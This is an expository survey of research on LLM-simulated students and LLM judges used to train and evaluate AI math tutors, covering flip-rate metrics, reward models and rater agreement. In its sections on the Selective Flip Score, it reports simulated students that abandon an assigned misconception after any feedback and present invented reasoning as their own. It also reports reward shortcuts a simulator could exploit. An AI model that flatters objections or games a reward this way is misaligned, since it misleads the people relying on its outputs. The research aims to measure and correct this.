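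A simulated student may also give the same wrong answer as a real student because of a different misconception, as Ikram and colleagues point out. A child who writes 38 for 50 − 28 may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, or she may believe that taking 8 from 0 leaves 8. A child with the first misconception will get 63 − 29 wrong, but a child with the second may well get it right. A developer can only tell such simulated students apart by giving them several problems, chosen so that the possible rules produce different answers.

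### Behaviour over a whole conversation

A simulated student that makes real students' mistakes may still be unusually easy to teach. For *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored the GPT-3.5 students in MathDial. Ten found these students rather attentive. Eight said that some of their own pupils give up or go quiet when stuck, which the simulated ones never did. One teacher said "there was always a reattempt". An AI tutor trained on such students gets no practice with children who stop answering.

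The simulated students also produced 68% of the words in their conversations, compared with 12% to 34% for real students in classroom transcripts and online language lessons. Those settings differ from mathematics tutoring, but real students' share was also low in the Eedi conversations. Students wrote 4.1 words per turn and tutors 14.8, which puts the students' share at about 22%.

The teachers who built MathDial had nevertheless rated 79% of its conversations as typical of a sixth-grader. Conversations can evidently seem plausible to teachers while differing from real ones in easily counted ways, so developers shouldn't rely on teachers' impressions alone.

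A simulated student may also lose its assigned character as the conversation goes on. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had five language models play students with traits related to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each student talked about its school day with a neutral partner for nine turns. Three language models rated how strongly the traits showed, from 0 to 36, and the simulated student filled in a questionnaire about itself at the same points.

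For simulated students with strong traits, the ratings fell by 4.0 points between the first three turns and the last three, while their self-descriptions changed by only 0.1. When the partner instead asked fixed questions about lessons, group work and homework, the ratings fell by just 0.1. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues caution that the free conversations may have moved on to topics where the traits had less opportunity to show, so the models may not have abandoned the role.

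The study didn't cover mathematical errors, but it suggests a useful precaution. To check whether a simulated child still has her misconception, it is better to give her new regrouping problems than to ask her to describe how she subtracts. A developer can do this every few turns in a test conversation where the tutor doesn't teach regrouping. If the child starts getting the problems right, the misconception has faded without teaching, and in training the tutor would have been rewarded for it. The turn-by-turn comparison with Eedi transcripts can't reveal this drift, because it restores the real student's words after every turn.

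### Whether the right mix of mistakes is enough

A tutor that will teach thousands of children doesn't need to train on a copy of each one. If a quarter of real pupils never regroup, it might be enough that a quarter of simulated pupils don't either, even if the simulator can't predict which real pupils those are. That would make the low scores for predicting errors on single turns much less worrying.

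But a simulated student's mistakes also have to fit together across problems. In the invented class, a quarter of the pupils answer 46 to 63 − 29, and the same pupils answer 43 to 72 − 35. Suppose a simulator draws each answer separately from the class's answers to that problem. It will give each of these wrong answers a quarter of the time, as the real class does, but both together only 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time. A tutor that sees 46 and sets a second problem to find out why will usually get an answer that doesn't fit the diagnosis. Training would then teach the tutor that follow-up questions don't help.

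The fine-tuned Llama models show some of this weakness. They matched the real students' mix of dialogue acts and of right and wrong answers much more closely than the prompted models did, although they were still correct too often. But their replies varied little from one student to the next, whereas some real students wrote at length and others seemed helpless throughout. Training a model on the correctness measure alone raised its correctness score but lowered its scores for dialogue acts, semantic similarity and tutor response.

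Li and colleagues' results also show that a group of simulated students can look more realistic than its members. When they averaged a model's difficulty estimates over several assumed ability levels, the average correlation with human difficulty rose from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's rose from 0.34 to 0.47. They attribute this to random errors cancelling out rather than to better simulation of students. Averaging helps estimate how hard a question is, but it doesn't make the individual student a tutor talks to any more realistic.

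Raters preferred the chess tutor trained on *StudentSim*'s pooled simulator, but this is only weak evidence that tutors can be trained without simulating individual students, because the reward heads may explain the preference. A more direct experiment would train two tutors on simulated classes that make each mistake equally often overall. In one class, each pupil would keep the same faulty rule from problem to problem, while in the other, each pupil's mistake would be drawn afresh for every problem. If real children learned equally well from both tutors, matching the overall mix of mistakes would be enough.

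## Checking whether the simulated student changes its mind for the right reason

A simulated pupil needs to apply a faulty rule consistently and give it up only for the right reason. Suppose she answers 46 to 63 − 29 because she took 3 from 9 instead of 9 from 3, and corrects herself only when a tutor points this out. If tutors are rewarded for her corrected answer, only those that find her mistake earn the reward. But if she corrects herself whatever the tutor writes, every tutor earns it. Comparing her first answers with real students' mistakes won't reveal this problem, because it only appears after the tutor replies.

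*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested whether simulated students change their minds for the right reason by keeping the mistake the same and changing the feedback.

### Three replies to the same mistake

The simulator receives a problem and a wrong answer that follows from a known misconception. Its prompt tells it to respond as a student who believes the answer is correct, but doesn't name the misconception. It then reads a teacher's feedback and gives its current answer. For the child's answer of 46, the three kinds of feedback might be:

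- Targeted feedback, which addresses her actual misconception: "You took 3 from 9, but the problem asks you to take 9 from 3."
- Misaligned feedback, which addresses a different but plausible one: "When you exchange a ten, remember to reduce the tens digit." The child never exchanged a ten.
- Generic feedback, which only reports the error. Do and colleagues always used "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"

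GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote the targeted and misaligned feedback. Its instructions forbade it to reveal the answer or solve the problem.

A flip is a reply that ends with the correct answer. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the flip rates after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, the Selective Flip Score is

SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

One metric measures how much more often a simulated student corrects itself after feedback on its actual misconception than after irrelevant or generic feedback. The score is 1 if the student always corrects itself after the targeted feedback and never after the other two kinds, and 0 if it corrects itself equally often after all three.

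Do and colleagues sampled about 1,000 problems from each of two collections. The Malrule problems come from *MalruleLib*, which pairs each one with the wrong answer that a particular faulty rule produces. The other collection consists of Eedi's multiple-choice questions, whose wrong options carry misconception labels. On the Malrule problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored

0.73 − ½(0.68 + 0.59) ≈ 0.09

and Qwen3-4B scored

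0.94 − ½(0.93 + 0.92) ≈ 0.01

The table gives the results for all seven models with the basic prompt. The flip rates are for Malrule.

| Model | F_T | F_M | F_G | SFS, Malrule | SFS, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-80B, instruct | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
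| Qwen3-80B, thinking | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Even the two Llama models are less selective than their scores suggest. The score is the sum of two parts:

SFS = (F_T − F_M) + ½(F_M − F_G)

The first part measures how much better a right diagnosis works than a wrong one, and the second measures how much better any detailed feedback works than "try again". For Llama-3.3-70B on Malrule, the first part is 0.02 and the second is 0.08, so most of its score comes from responding to detailed feedback, whether or not it fits the mistake.

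Do and colleagues also tried a reflective prompt, in which they told the simulator to consider whether the feedback connected to how it had approached the problem. This changed the score by no more than 0.01 for each of the five Qwen and GPT models. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 0.09 to 0.14 on Malrule, mainly because the model flipped less often after "try again". On Eedi, its score fell from 0.11 to 0.08, and its flip rate was 0.65 after both right and wrong diagnoses.

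### Solving the problem again

This probably happens because the model treats any sign of an error as a cue to solve the problem again using its full knowledge. Do and colleagues call this sycophantic problem solving because the model drops the student's belief as soon as a teacher objects.

In one example, the equation is |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution because an absolute value can't be negative. The simulated student had answered 13, and the misaligned feedback was only about treating x + 1 as a single quantity inside the bars. The thinking version of Qwen3-80B replied that it "totally forgot that absolute value can never be negative" and concluded that there was no solution. The feedback hadn't mentioned negative values, so the model supplied that idea itself and presented it as something the student had remembered.

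The fault is hard to spot in a transcript. Do and colleagues separated flips that came with an explanation from bare agreement such as "Oh, you're right", and found that bare agreement was rare. Most replies contained a sensible correction that seemed to engage with the feedback, even when the feedback was irrelevant. The guidance responsiveness measure in *StudentSim* can't detect the fault either, because it includes no irrelevant guidance for comparison.

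Do and colleagues find a strong negative correlation between SFS and F_G, their measure of a model's ability to solve problems without help. Part of that correlation comes from the SFS formula, which subtracts half of F_G. But the gap between right and wrong diagnoses, which doesn't involve F_G, shows the same pattern. On Malrule it is 0.05 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.01 or 0.02 for the other six models. Using a stronger model as the student therefore won't help, and using a small one doesn't guarantee a higher score, since Qwen3-4B scores as low as models many times its size.

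A two-turn version of the test checked whether a simulator holds on to a misconception better after committing to it. Each model explained its wrong answer in a sentence before receiving feedback. Several of the stronger models gave coherent explanations that matched the intended misconception, according to another language model, GPT-4o-mini, but still abandoned the misconception after any feedback. Qwen3-4B explained itself poorly and became less stable, with more confused replies and new wrong answers. These results are another reason not to rely on a simulated student's own account of its mistake.

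### How little the tutor can learn

If Qwen3-4B plays the student and each correct answer scores one point, a tutor that finds the misconception averages 0.94, one that names the wrong misconception averages 0.93, and one that only writes "try again" averages 0.92. A penalty of 0.03 for longer messages would make "try again" the highest-scoring reply.

Do and colleagues don't calculate how many dialogues a developer would need to detect such a small difference. A separate estimate is possible with the usual formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂:

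n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of dialogues of each kind, and the constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For rates of 0.94 and 0.93, n is about 9,500. For a selective student who flips 90% of the time after a right diagnosis and 30% after a wrong one, n is 7.

The larger number, 9,500 dialogues in each of two groups, adds up to 19,000, about as many as a whole training run. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor held about 16,000 dialogues, eight on each of roughly 2,000 problems. Their student was Llama-3.1-8B, whose Malrule rates of 0.73 and 0.68 would require only about 1,300 dialogues of each kind. They also averaged the results of eight attempts per dialogue, which makes each dialogue more informative than a single flip. Their reward probably carried some information about diagnosis, though much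 less than a selective student would have provided.

The same noise affects GRPO. Suppose it compares eight dialogues with Qwen3-4B, four with the right diagnosis and four with a wrong one, and each gets a point if the student changes its mind. In 58% of such groups, all eight get the point and the tutor learns nothing. When exactly one dialogue fails, it contains the right diagnosis 46% of the time, and GRPO then makes that diagnosis less probable.

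If the simulated student responds unrealistically to hints, testing the finished tutor on the same simulator won't expose the problem. Adak and colleagues warn that such responses bias both what the tutor learns and the score it later receives.

### Training the simulator to keep its misconception

Do and colleagues then tried to fix two of the models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, by training them to be selective. GPT-4o-mini wrote three suitable student replies to each piece of feedback. In a suitable reply to targeted feedback, the student corrects the answer and engages with the feedback. After the other two kinds, the student defends the old answer, keeps it without comment or expresses confusion. In one example, a student makes the same mistake as the child and gets 63 for 182 − 125. The student pushes back by asking, "Why can't I subtract the smaller digit from the larger one in each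 column?"

Fine-tuning on about 7,100 such replies for Malrule and 6,000 for Eedi raised the scores by these amounts, compared with the reflective prompt:

| Model | Malrule | Eedi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.555 | +0.250 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.447 | +0.090 |

DPO added little to this. GRPO did better with a reward that follows the score directly. After targeted feedback, the simulator earns 1 for a flip and −1 otherwise. After misaligned or generic feedback, it earns −0.5 for a flip and 0.5 otherwise. If the three kinds of feedback are equally common, the average reward is

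⅓(2F_T − 1) + ⅓(½ − F_M) + ⅓(½ − F_G) = ⅔ SFS

In three of the four combinations of model and problem set, GRPO raised the flip rate after targeted feedback without raising it after misaligned feedback. The exception was Llama on Eedi, where both rates rose. Do and colleagues suggest that Eedi divides misconceptions so finely that a weaker model confuses similar ones.

A simulator could achieve much of these large gains with a shortcut, because the generic feedback was always the same sentence. If Qwen3-4B had learned only to keep its answer whenever it read that sentence, its F_G on Malrule would have fallen from 0.93 to 0 and its score would have risen by 0.465, even if it could not tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one. The actual fine-tuning also sharply reduced flips after misaligned feedback, which this shortcut would not do. Still, the gap between F_T and F_M is a better measure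 of the improvement than the total score. The shortcut could also explain some of the improvement when a simulator trained on one problem set was tested on the other, because both sets used the same generic sentence.

GRPO's reward also depends only on whether the final answer is correct. After a wrong diagnosis, the simulated child gets 0.5 for defending her answer of 46, but she would get the same reward for switching to 12. Training on this reward alone could produce a student who resists wrong diagnoses without keeping her misconception. Starting from the fine-tuned model and penalising departures from it should reduce that risk.

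Language models wrote the feedback and the training replies and judged the results, and all the problems were in math. Do and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend more feedback and evaluation by people.

### Keeping the student's knowledge in a separate record

Another way to prevent re-solving is to decide what the student has learned before letting it answer. *AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) builds its simulated student this way, citing Do and colleagues' finding as a reason. Like PEARL's simulated student, it has a record of which ideas it has mastered, and the record can include false beliefs, such as "twice means two more". After each tutor message, one call to the language model updates the record, and a second call, which cannot change the record, uses it to produce the student's answer.

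This simulated student's score depends heavily on the kind of help it gets. On GSM8K's word problems, the simulated students solved 4.3% at the first attempt. After up to five messages from a tutor, they had solved 8.4% if the tutor gave only brief hints, 23.0% if it contrasted the student's reasoning with the correct reasoning (the approach closest to targeted feedback), and 66.4% if it gave only worked examples of similar problems. Gaps this wide make the reward much easier to learn from, but they are between styles of help. A worked example shows a complete method, so it may succeed whatever the student's misconception was.

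Ambati and colleagues come closer to testing whether a tutor diagnoses the student's misunderstanding. They trained one tutor that could read the whole conversation and another that saw only the problem and its solution. On GSM8K, students solved 72.7% of problems with the first tutor and 50.6% with the second, so reading the student's work clearly helped. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science and language questions, the tutor that never saw the student's words did better, at 66.7% against 63.9%. Training on ScienceQA apparently gave the tutor no reason to find out what the student had misunderstood.

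The record doesn't fully control the student either. A language model judge found that when a reply reached a step that depended on a gap or false belief, it followed the record 63.7% of the time before tutoring and 76.1% after feedback. Human annotators found that 21 of 31 such steps matched the record, though they often disagreed with one another. The updates looked more reliable, because the judge found that the tutor's feedback supported 29 of 31. Ambati and colleagues did not try deliberately wrong diagnoses, so their student's Selective Flip Score is unknown.

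### How real students respond

The score is based on an ideal student who gives up a misconception when, and only when, feedback addresses it. Real students sometimes keep a misconception after feedback has addressed it, and sometimes give one up without such feedback.

Real pupils often stay wrong even after feedback that addresses their particular mistake. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial at five British schools in which pupils aged 13 to 15 retried multiple-choice questions they had got wrong. After reading a prepared hint about their mistake, 65.4% chose the right answer. Guessing among the three remaining options would give 33.3%, so some of those pupils probably guessed, and fewer than two thirds had understood the hint. After a live chat with a human tutor, 91.2% chose the right answer. In Do and colleagues'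 test on Eedi questions, five of the seven models corrected themselves at least 95% of the time after a few sentences of feedback. The comparison is rough because the questions and hints differed, but it suggests that most simulators learn too easily even from good feedback.

Real students also recover after feedback that contains no diagnosis, because some errors are only slips. *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Granting Multiple Tries* (2014) describes others who submit a wrong result in online homework and then start the whole problem again instead of examining their work. But real students who start again still have the same incomplete knowledge.

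The closest evidence from human students on the child's kind of mistake comes from a small study of subtraction, *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring* (Nicolson, 1992). It split a class of nine-year-olds into two matched groups, who each practised with a computer program for two half-hour sessions. After an error, one group was told the likely bug and the other was told "Bad luck, please try again". Both versions of the program could explain the correct method. Scores on paper tests rose by 0.75 standard deviations with the diagnoses and 0.30 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Bugs fell significantly more with the diagnoses, but a few children who had started badly accounted for most of the reduction.

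A larger body of work on algebra suggests the opposite. According to Nicolson, *Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students* (Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues, 1989) compared tutors who explained why a student's particular error was wrong with tutors who ignored the error and retaught the correct procedure. Both groups of students improved equally and did better than students who got no help.

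This is a problem for the score, because none of its three kinds of feedback is reteaching. A simulated student trained to resist everything except a diagnosis might also resist a clear explanation of regrouping, and a tutor trained with that student would learn to avoid a method that works for people. Misaligned feedback can be useful for the same reason. Telling the child to reduce the tens digit after exchanging a ten doesn't address her mistake, but it may remind her that she can exchange a ten.

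The content of feedback does matter to real learners, at least compared with retries alone. *E-learning with multiple-try-feedback* (Schwerter, Wortha and Gerjets, 2022) followed 87 sociology students through a statistics course in which some weeks' exercises gave hints after a wrong answer and others only allowed another try. The students did better with hints, both during the session and on a question a week later. A faithful simulated student should therefore improve more after useful feedback than after generic feedback, but none of these studies measures how much more, and none includes deliberately wrong diagnoses.

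Such data would not be hard to collect. In *Differences in Reaction to Immediate Feedback and Opportunity to Revise Answers* (Attali, Laitusis and Stone, 2015), eighth-graders solved mathematics problems with immediate feedback and a chance to revise their answers. This design can yield a human flip rate after generic feedback. To get the rate after wrong diagnoses, researchers could search tutoring records for cases where the tutor misread the student's mistake, so that they don't have to mislead children on purpose. A developer could then train the simulator to match all three human rates instead of pushing its score towards 1. Until those rates are measured, a score near 0 is a good reason to reject a simulator, but a score of 0.6 doesn't show that a simulator is more realistic than one that scores 0.3.

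## Using a language model to grade teaching and clarity

An LLM judge scores the tutor's words directly, so it doesn't need a simulated child who changes her mind for the right reason. If a tutor responds to 63 − 29 = 46 by asking "Which number are you taking away in the ones column?", the judge can credit the question before anyone answers it. But its scores are useful only if they agree with some better measure of teaching.

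### Building a judge

The developer first decides whether the judge reads a single tutor message, a whole dialogue or a written explanation. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, which describes Google's LearnLM-Tutor, Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) note that single messages are easier to rate, but that some qualities of teaching only appear over a conversation. A judge can see from one message that the tutor gave away the answer, 34, but needs the whole dialogue to see whether the tutor gradually left more of the work to the child. A written explanation contains no words from a pupil, so the rubric has to state who the reader is and what she already knows.

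The developer then chooses the form of the verdict.

| Form | Example for a reply to 63 − 29 = 46 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no criterion | Does the reply give away 34? No | Ignores whatever the criterion leaves out |
| Scale | Guidance: 4 out of 5 | People and models use the numbers differently |
| Pairwise choice | The question about the ones column beats "Try again" | Can depend on the order of the replies, and both may be bad |
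| Trained reward model | 4.6 | Learns whatever separates good from bad in its training pairs |

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used yes/no verdicts to decide when a tutor incurs the penalty λ. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) shows the weakness of such verdicts. It scored suggestions for tutors with a classifier that checks whether praise and corrections follow good practice. The smallest of three models, Llama3-8B, got the highest ratings, with 68% of its responses to errors judged sound, compared with 55% for GPT-4o. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. But the classifier didn't check for garbled text, which Llama3-8B sometimes produced, or for the number of suggestions. Llama3-8B gave the requested three only 35% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4o.

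A rubric therefore needs to prioritize its criteria. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026), four annotators compared tutor replies and then agreed on an order of importance. They put factual correctness first, followed by identifying the mistake, guiding the student step by step, addressing the core misconception, withholding the final answer and being clear. If hints have already failed, however, they thought the tutor should give the solution. A judge can apply this exception only if its input includes the earlier conversation.

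Finally, several qualified people independently label the same examples, which should include close calls, and the developer keeps these examples out of the judge's prompt and training data. Petukhova and Kochmar's annotators agreed perfectly on pairs of replies that a rough scoring formula had placed far apart, but less well on closer pairs. Eight replies from one tutor to the same child will often be close, so a judge that has proved accurate only on easy pairs may be of little use in training.

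### The MathTutorBench reward model

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) introduced the reward model that produced the pedagogy scores for DeepSeek V3 and LearnLM. The reward model is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on pairs of replies.

Of the pairs, 3,615 came from MathDial. In these, the better reply is a human tutor's question from early in the conversation, and the worse one is text from the written solution. The other 4,521 came from MRBench, a collection of replies by people and language models to students' mistakes. Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) labelled these replies on eight criteria in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*. The better reply in each pair is the one that meets more of the criteria, with each criterion counted equally.

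The model gives each reply a score r. The difference between two scores gives the probability that the first reply is better:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the scores are equal, P is 0.5, and if the first is higher by 2, P is 0.88. Training adjusts the model to raise P for the better reply in each pair.

Macina and colleagues tested the model on 482 pairs of replies from Bridge, a set of real online tutoring conversations in which expert teachers had rewritten novice tutors' replies. The model scored the expert's version higher 84% of the time. Language models prompted to act as judges did so less than 70% of the time, even though the researchers randomised the order of the replies to limit bias towards one position.

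One of their examples suggests what the model learned. Margaret needs two sandwiches for each of 24 people, and a dozen mini croissants costs $8. A student correctly works out that she needs 48 sandwiches but then assumes that each takes two croissants, and so gets $64 instead of $32. The model gave these scores:

| Tutor's reply, in brief | Score |
|---|---|
| The calculations are correct | −4.25 |
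| She needs four dozen, so the cost is 8 × 4 | −1.91 |
| How many sandwiches does Margaret need? | 4.59 |
| Why did you multiply 24 by 2? | 7.47 |
| How many croissants does each sandwich require? | 7.66 |

The model correctly scores confirming a wrong answer lowest, and it scores questions clearly higher than answers. But only the last question addresses the student's mistake, since multiplying 24 by 2 was correct. Macina and colleagues describe both of the top questions as directing the student to the exact error. By the formula, the model's scores give the last question only a 55% chance of being better than the one about 24 × 2.

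The Bridge test would hardly reveal this weakness, because the novices' replies are so poor. In the 60 Bridge conversations that Maurya and colleagues labelled, only one novice reply made clear what the student should do next. Across the whole collection, 76% of expert replies did. Macina and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect only this quality, and it picked the expert's reply in 78% of the Bridge pairs, close to the full model's 84%.

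Other researchers have since tried the model on harder comparisons.

| What the model had to match | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expert teachers' replies over novices' replies | 84% |
| Preferences of Petukhova and Kochmar's annotators between single replies | 69% |
| Experienced teachers' preferences between whole dialogues, in *PEARL* | 51% |

The 69% may even be too high, because the model's training data overlaps with the conversations in that test. Petukhova and Kochmar trained a smaller model that reached 74% on the same test. It learned from labelled replies and from pairs that matched a reply with a version in which Claude Sonnet 4 had improved one aspect, such as how well it located the mistake. But they tried 17 mixtures of training data with this model and reported the best results on that test, so some of its advantage may be luck.

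### Google's LearnLM rubrics

In 2024, Jurenka and colleagues at Google instead started from five principles: encourage active learning, manage cognitive load, deepen metacognition, stimulate curiosity and adapt to the learner. With teachers' help, they turned each principle into behaviours that a rater can look for. For active learning, the automatic judges checked whether the tutor withheld the answer, guided the learner towards it and kept the learner engaged.

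Educators rated single messages, whole conversations and pairs of conversations. For each message, they first decided whether each of nine teaching moves was appropriate at that point, then whether the tutor had made it. This kept them from marking a tutor down for not correcting a mistake when the learner hadn't made one.

Each automatic judge scored one criterion on test conversations designed for it, and was given the correct solution where relevant. In one conversation, a learner mixes up the charges in dissolved salt, saying that the sodium ions are negative and the chlorine ions positive. A reply that corrected the charges scored 1, while one that praised the learner's understanding and asked for an explanation scored 0.

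As Jurenka and colleagues improved their tutor, the judges' average scores rose along with the educators' ratings. This is good evidence for using the judges to compare versions of a tutor, but it doesn't show that they rate individual replies correctly. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, whereas reinforcement learning rewards each reply or dialogue separately. The team also warns that a judge's prompt may fit the examples used to develop it and miss subtler faults in new replies.

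They also found a conflict between criteria. Learners complained that earlier versions of the tutor slowed them down and frustrated them with unnecessary questions. When the team made the tutor answer more readily, its rating for not giving away answers too quickly fell. Under a rubric that simply added up the ratings, that fall would count as worse teaching, even though the team had intended it.

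These rubrics were for a tutor built on Gemini 1.0. According to Macina and colleagues, later work on LearnLM put more weight on which replies people preferred and on whether a model follows teaching instructions in its prompt. In 2025, Google and Eedi measured pupils' answers in the trial at five British schools. PEARL's newer judge also uses a rubric.

### Why high agreement can mean little

An agreement rate like the 82% between PEARL's judge and teachers is impressive only if chance would produce a much lower rate. Suppose a teacher and a judge each read 100 replies and decide, for each one, whether the tutor recognised that 46 is wrong.

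| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: yes | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| Teacher: no | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 92 replies, but the judge catches only one of the five replies that the teacher rejected. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e expected if the two had given their verdicts independently:

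κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Both say yes to 95% of the replies, so the agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Such lopsided labels are common in real data. In MRBench, GPT-4 recognised the student's mistake in 94% of its replies, so a judge that labelled every reply yes would match the annotators' labels on 94% of them and have a kappa of 0. A developer should publish the whole table for each criterion, because kappa alone doesn't show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict.

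Human annotators' agreement with one another is a benchmark for AI graders. Maurya and colleagues' annotators had an average kappa of 0.71. Petukhova and Kochmar's annotators reached 0.72 on a version of kappa for more than two raters, but only 0.62 on close pairs. An AI judge that matched one of these annotators perfectly would still disagree fairly often with the others.

### Agreement on particular criteria

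Maurya and colleagues compared human labels of tutor replies with scores from two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus2, a model trained to evaluate text. The correlations were mostly negative, except for whether a reply sounded human. A reward based on a negatively correlated score would push the tutor towards replies that people rate lower. The test used only one prompt and two fairly weak models, so it is weak evidence of what a better judge can do.

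Trained systems have done better. Petukhova and Kochmar describe a 2025 competition in which more than 50 teams built judges for four of the criteria. The measure was macro F1, which penalises both missed and falsely assigned labels and counts rare labels as much as common ones. The best system scored 71.8 out of 100 at judging whether the tutor recognised the mistake, but 58.3 at judging whether it gave good guidance. A judge can often tell from wording such as "not quite" that the tutor recognised a mistake, but to assess guidance it has to check that the advice is correct and relevant to the student's error.

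Petukhova and Kochmar prompted GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to choose which of two replies was better overall. The models' accuracy on 337 pairs ranged from 58% to 66%, and combining the three raised it only to 67%. Putting the annotators' order of importance into the prompt worked no better than a plain list of guidelines. Stronger models are now available and may well do better.

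In *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration*, Kadir (2026) had six newer AI judges, including Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT-5.2, and six educators or education researchers compare 24 pairs of dialogues. One dialogue in each pair came from Kadir's own system, in which fixed rules choose the teaching move and a language model only puts it into words. The other came from the same language model working from a single prompt. The table gives average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for four of the seven criteria.

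| Criterion | Rule-based tutor: people | Rule-based tutor: judges | Prompted tutor: people | Prompted tutor: judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptivity | 4.62 | 4.82 | 2.96 | 3.55 |
| Scaffolding and guidance | 4.67 | 4.78 | 2.68 | 2.94 |
| Ethical reasoning | 4.88 | 4.95 | 4.01 | 4.10 |
| Engagement | 4.29 | 4.86 | 3.12 | 3.42 |

The judges ranked the tutors in the same order as the people did on all four criteria but gave consistently higher scores. The gap was largest for the prompted tutor's adaptivity, which the judges scored 0.59 points higher than the people did. A developer who requires a score of at least 3.5 for adaptivity would accept this tutor based on the judges' scores but reject it based on the people's.

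Overall, the people preferred Kadir's tutor in 91.7% of comparisons and the judges in 79.2%. These figures don't show that the two groups agreed about particular dialogues. Even if their choices were unrelated, a randomly chosen person and judge would agree about 74% of the time, because both groups usually chose the same tutor. The two tutors were also very different, which makes this another easy test.

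### What the raters reward

A judge that copies human ratings will also copy their biases, so it helps to know what the ratings depend on. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, analysed 2,444 replies by people and language models in 296 dialogues. They scored each reply by adding up its labels for recognising the mistake, locating it, giving guidance and making the next step clear, then looked for features that distinguished higher-rated from lower-rated replies to the same student.

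Each number below is the difference in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in one feature, with the other features held constant.

| Feature of the reply | Association with rating |
|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +0.65 |
| Pressing for accuracy (getting the student to reconsider the answer) | +0.59 |
| Restating what the student said | +0.35 |
| Pressing for reasoning (asking the student to explain) | +0.21 |
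| Ease of reading | No detectable association |
| Length | No detectable association |
| Politeness | −0.16 |
| Agency (language of intention and action) | −0.69 |

The result for pressing for accuracy makes sense, but it follows partly from how the replies were rated. A reply that gets the student to reconsider an answer usually signals a mistake, which raises its rating. The classifier that detected pressing for accuracy was also weak. When Abdulsalam and Aroyehun checked it against their own labels, it ranked a reply with the feature above one without it only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

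The example prompt limited the language models to one sentence, so the length result doesn't show whether raters would be indifferent to length in much longer replies, such as a 300-word answer. A longer reply may also earn a higher rating because it has room for a useful question, and an analysis that holds such features constant would attribute the higher rating to the question, not the length.

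Politeness seems to lower ratings mainly when it replaces help. "That is a good try" is polite but gives the student nothing to do. When Abdulsalam and Aroyehun analysed the four criteria separately, politeness was negatively associated with only one, making the next step clear. Developers therefore have no good reason to penalise politeness itself.

The result for agency is harder to interpret. One of the human replies with the most agentic language was "Great try! What was your first step?", written to a student who had answered 99 for 6 × 9 + 2. Petukhova and Kochmar's formula, which gives most weight to locating the mistake, guidance and coherence, scored this reply 3.30 out of 4.55 and gave full marks to a reply that explained the order of operations. Yet their annotators preferred the question, because it let the student find the mistake. A judge trained to reproduce the labels would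 learn to score the explanation higher.

### Expert opinion, clarity and test results

A developer can validate a judge against experts' opinions, readers' own sense of clarity, or readers' test results. These measures can disagree. A teacher may admire a question that leaves a child confused, and a child may find an explanation clear and still think 72 − 35 is 43.

The studies of judges relied almost entirely on opinion, and often not on teachers' opinions.

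| Study | Source of the human judgement | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Macina and colleagues | Expert teachers' rewrites of novices' replies | Expert opinion, indirectly |
| Jurenka and colleagues | Educators' ratings | Expert opinion |
| Kadir | Educators and education researchers | Expert opinion |
| Maurya and colleagues | Computer-science postgraduates | Opinion of trained raters |
| Petukhova and Kochmar | Graduates in computer science or language processing | Opinion of trained raters |
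| Abdulsalam and Aroyehun | Existing labels, including those from MRBench | Opinion of trained raters |
| Borchers and Shou | Human labels of tutors' responses | Rater opinion |

Maurya and colleagues didn't require teaching experience because they wanted raters to judge replies as a potential user might. This is reasonable, but an adult with a computer-science degree can't easily tell what will confuse a nine-year-old. The raters' labels are therefore a weak substitute for teachers' expertise or children's sense of clarity.

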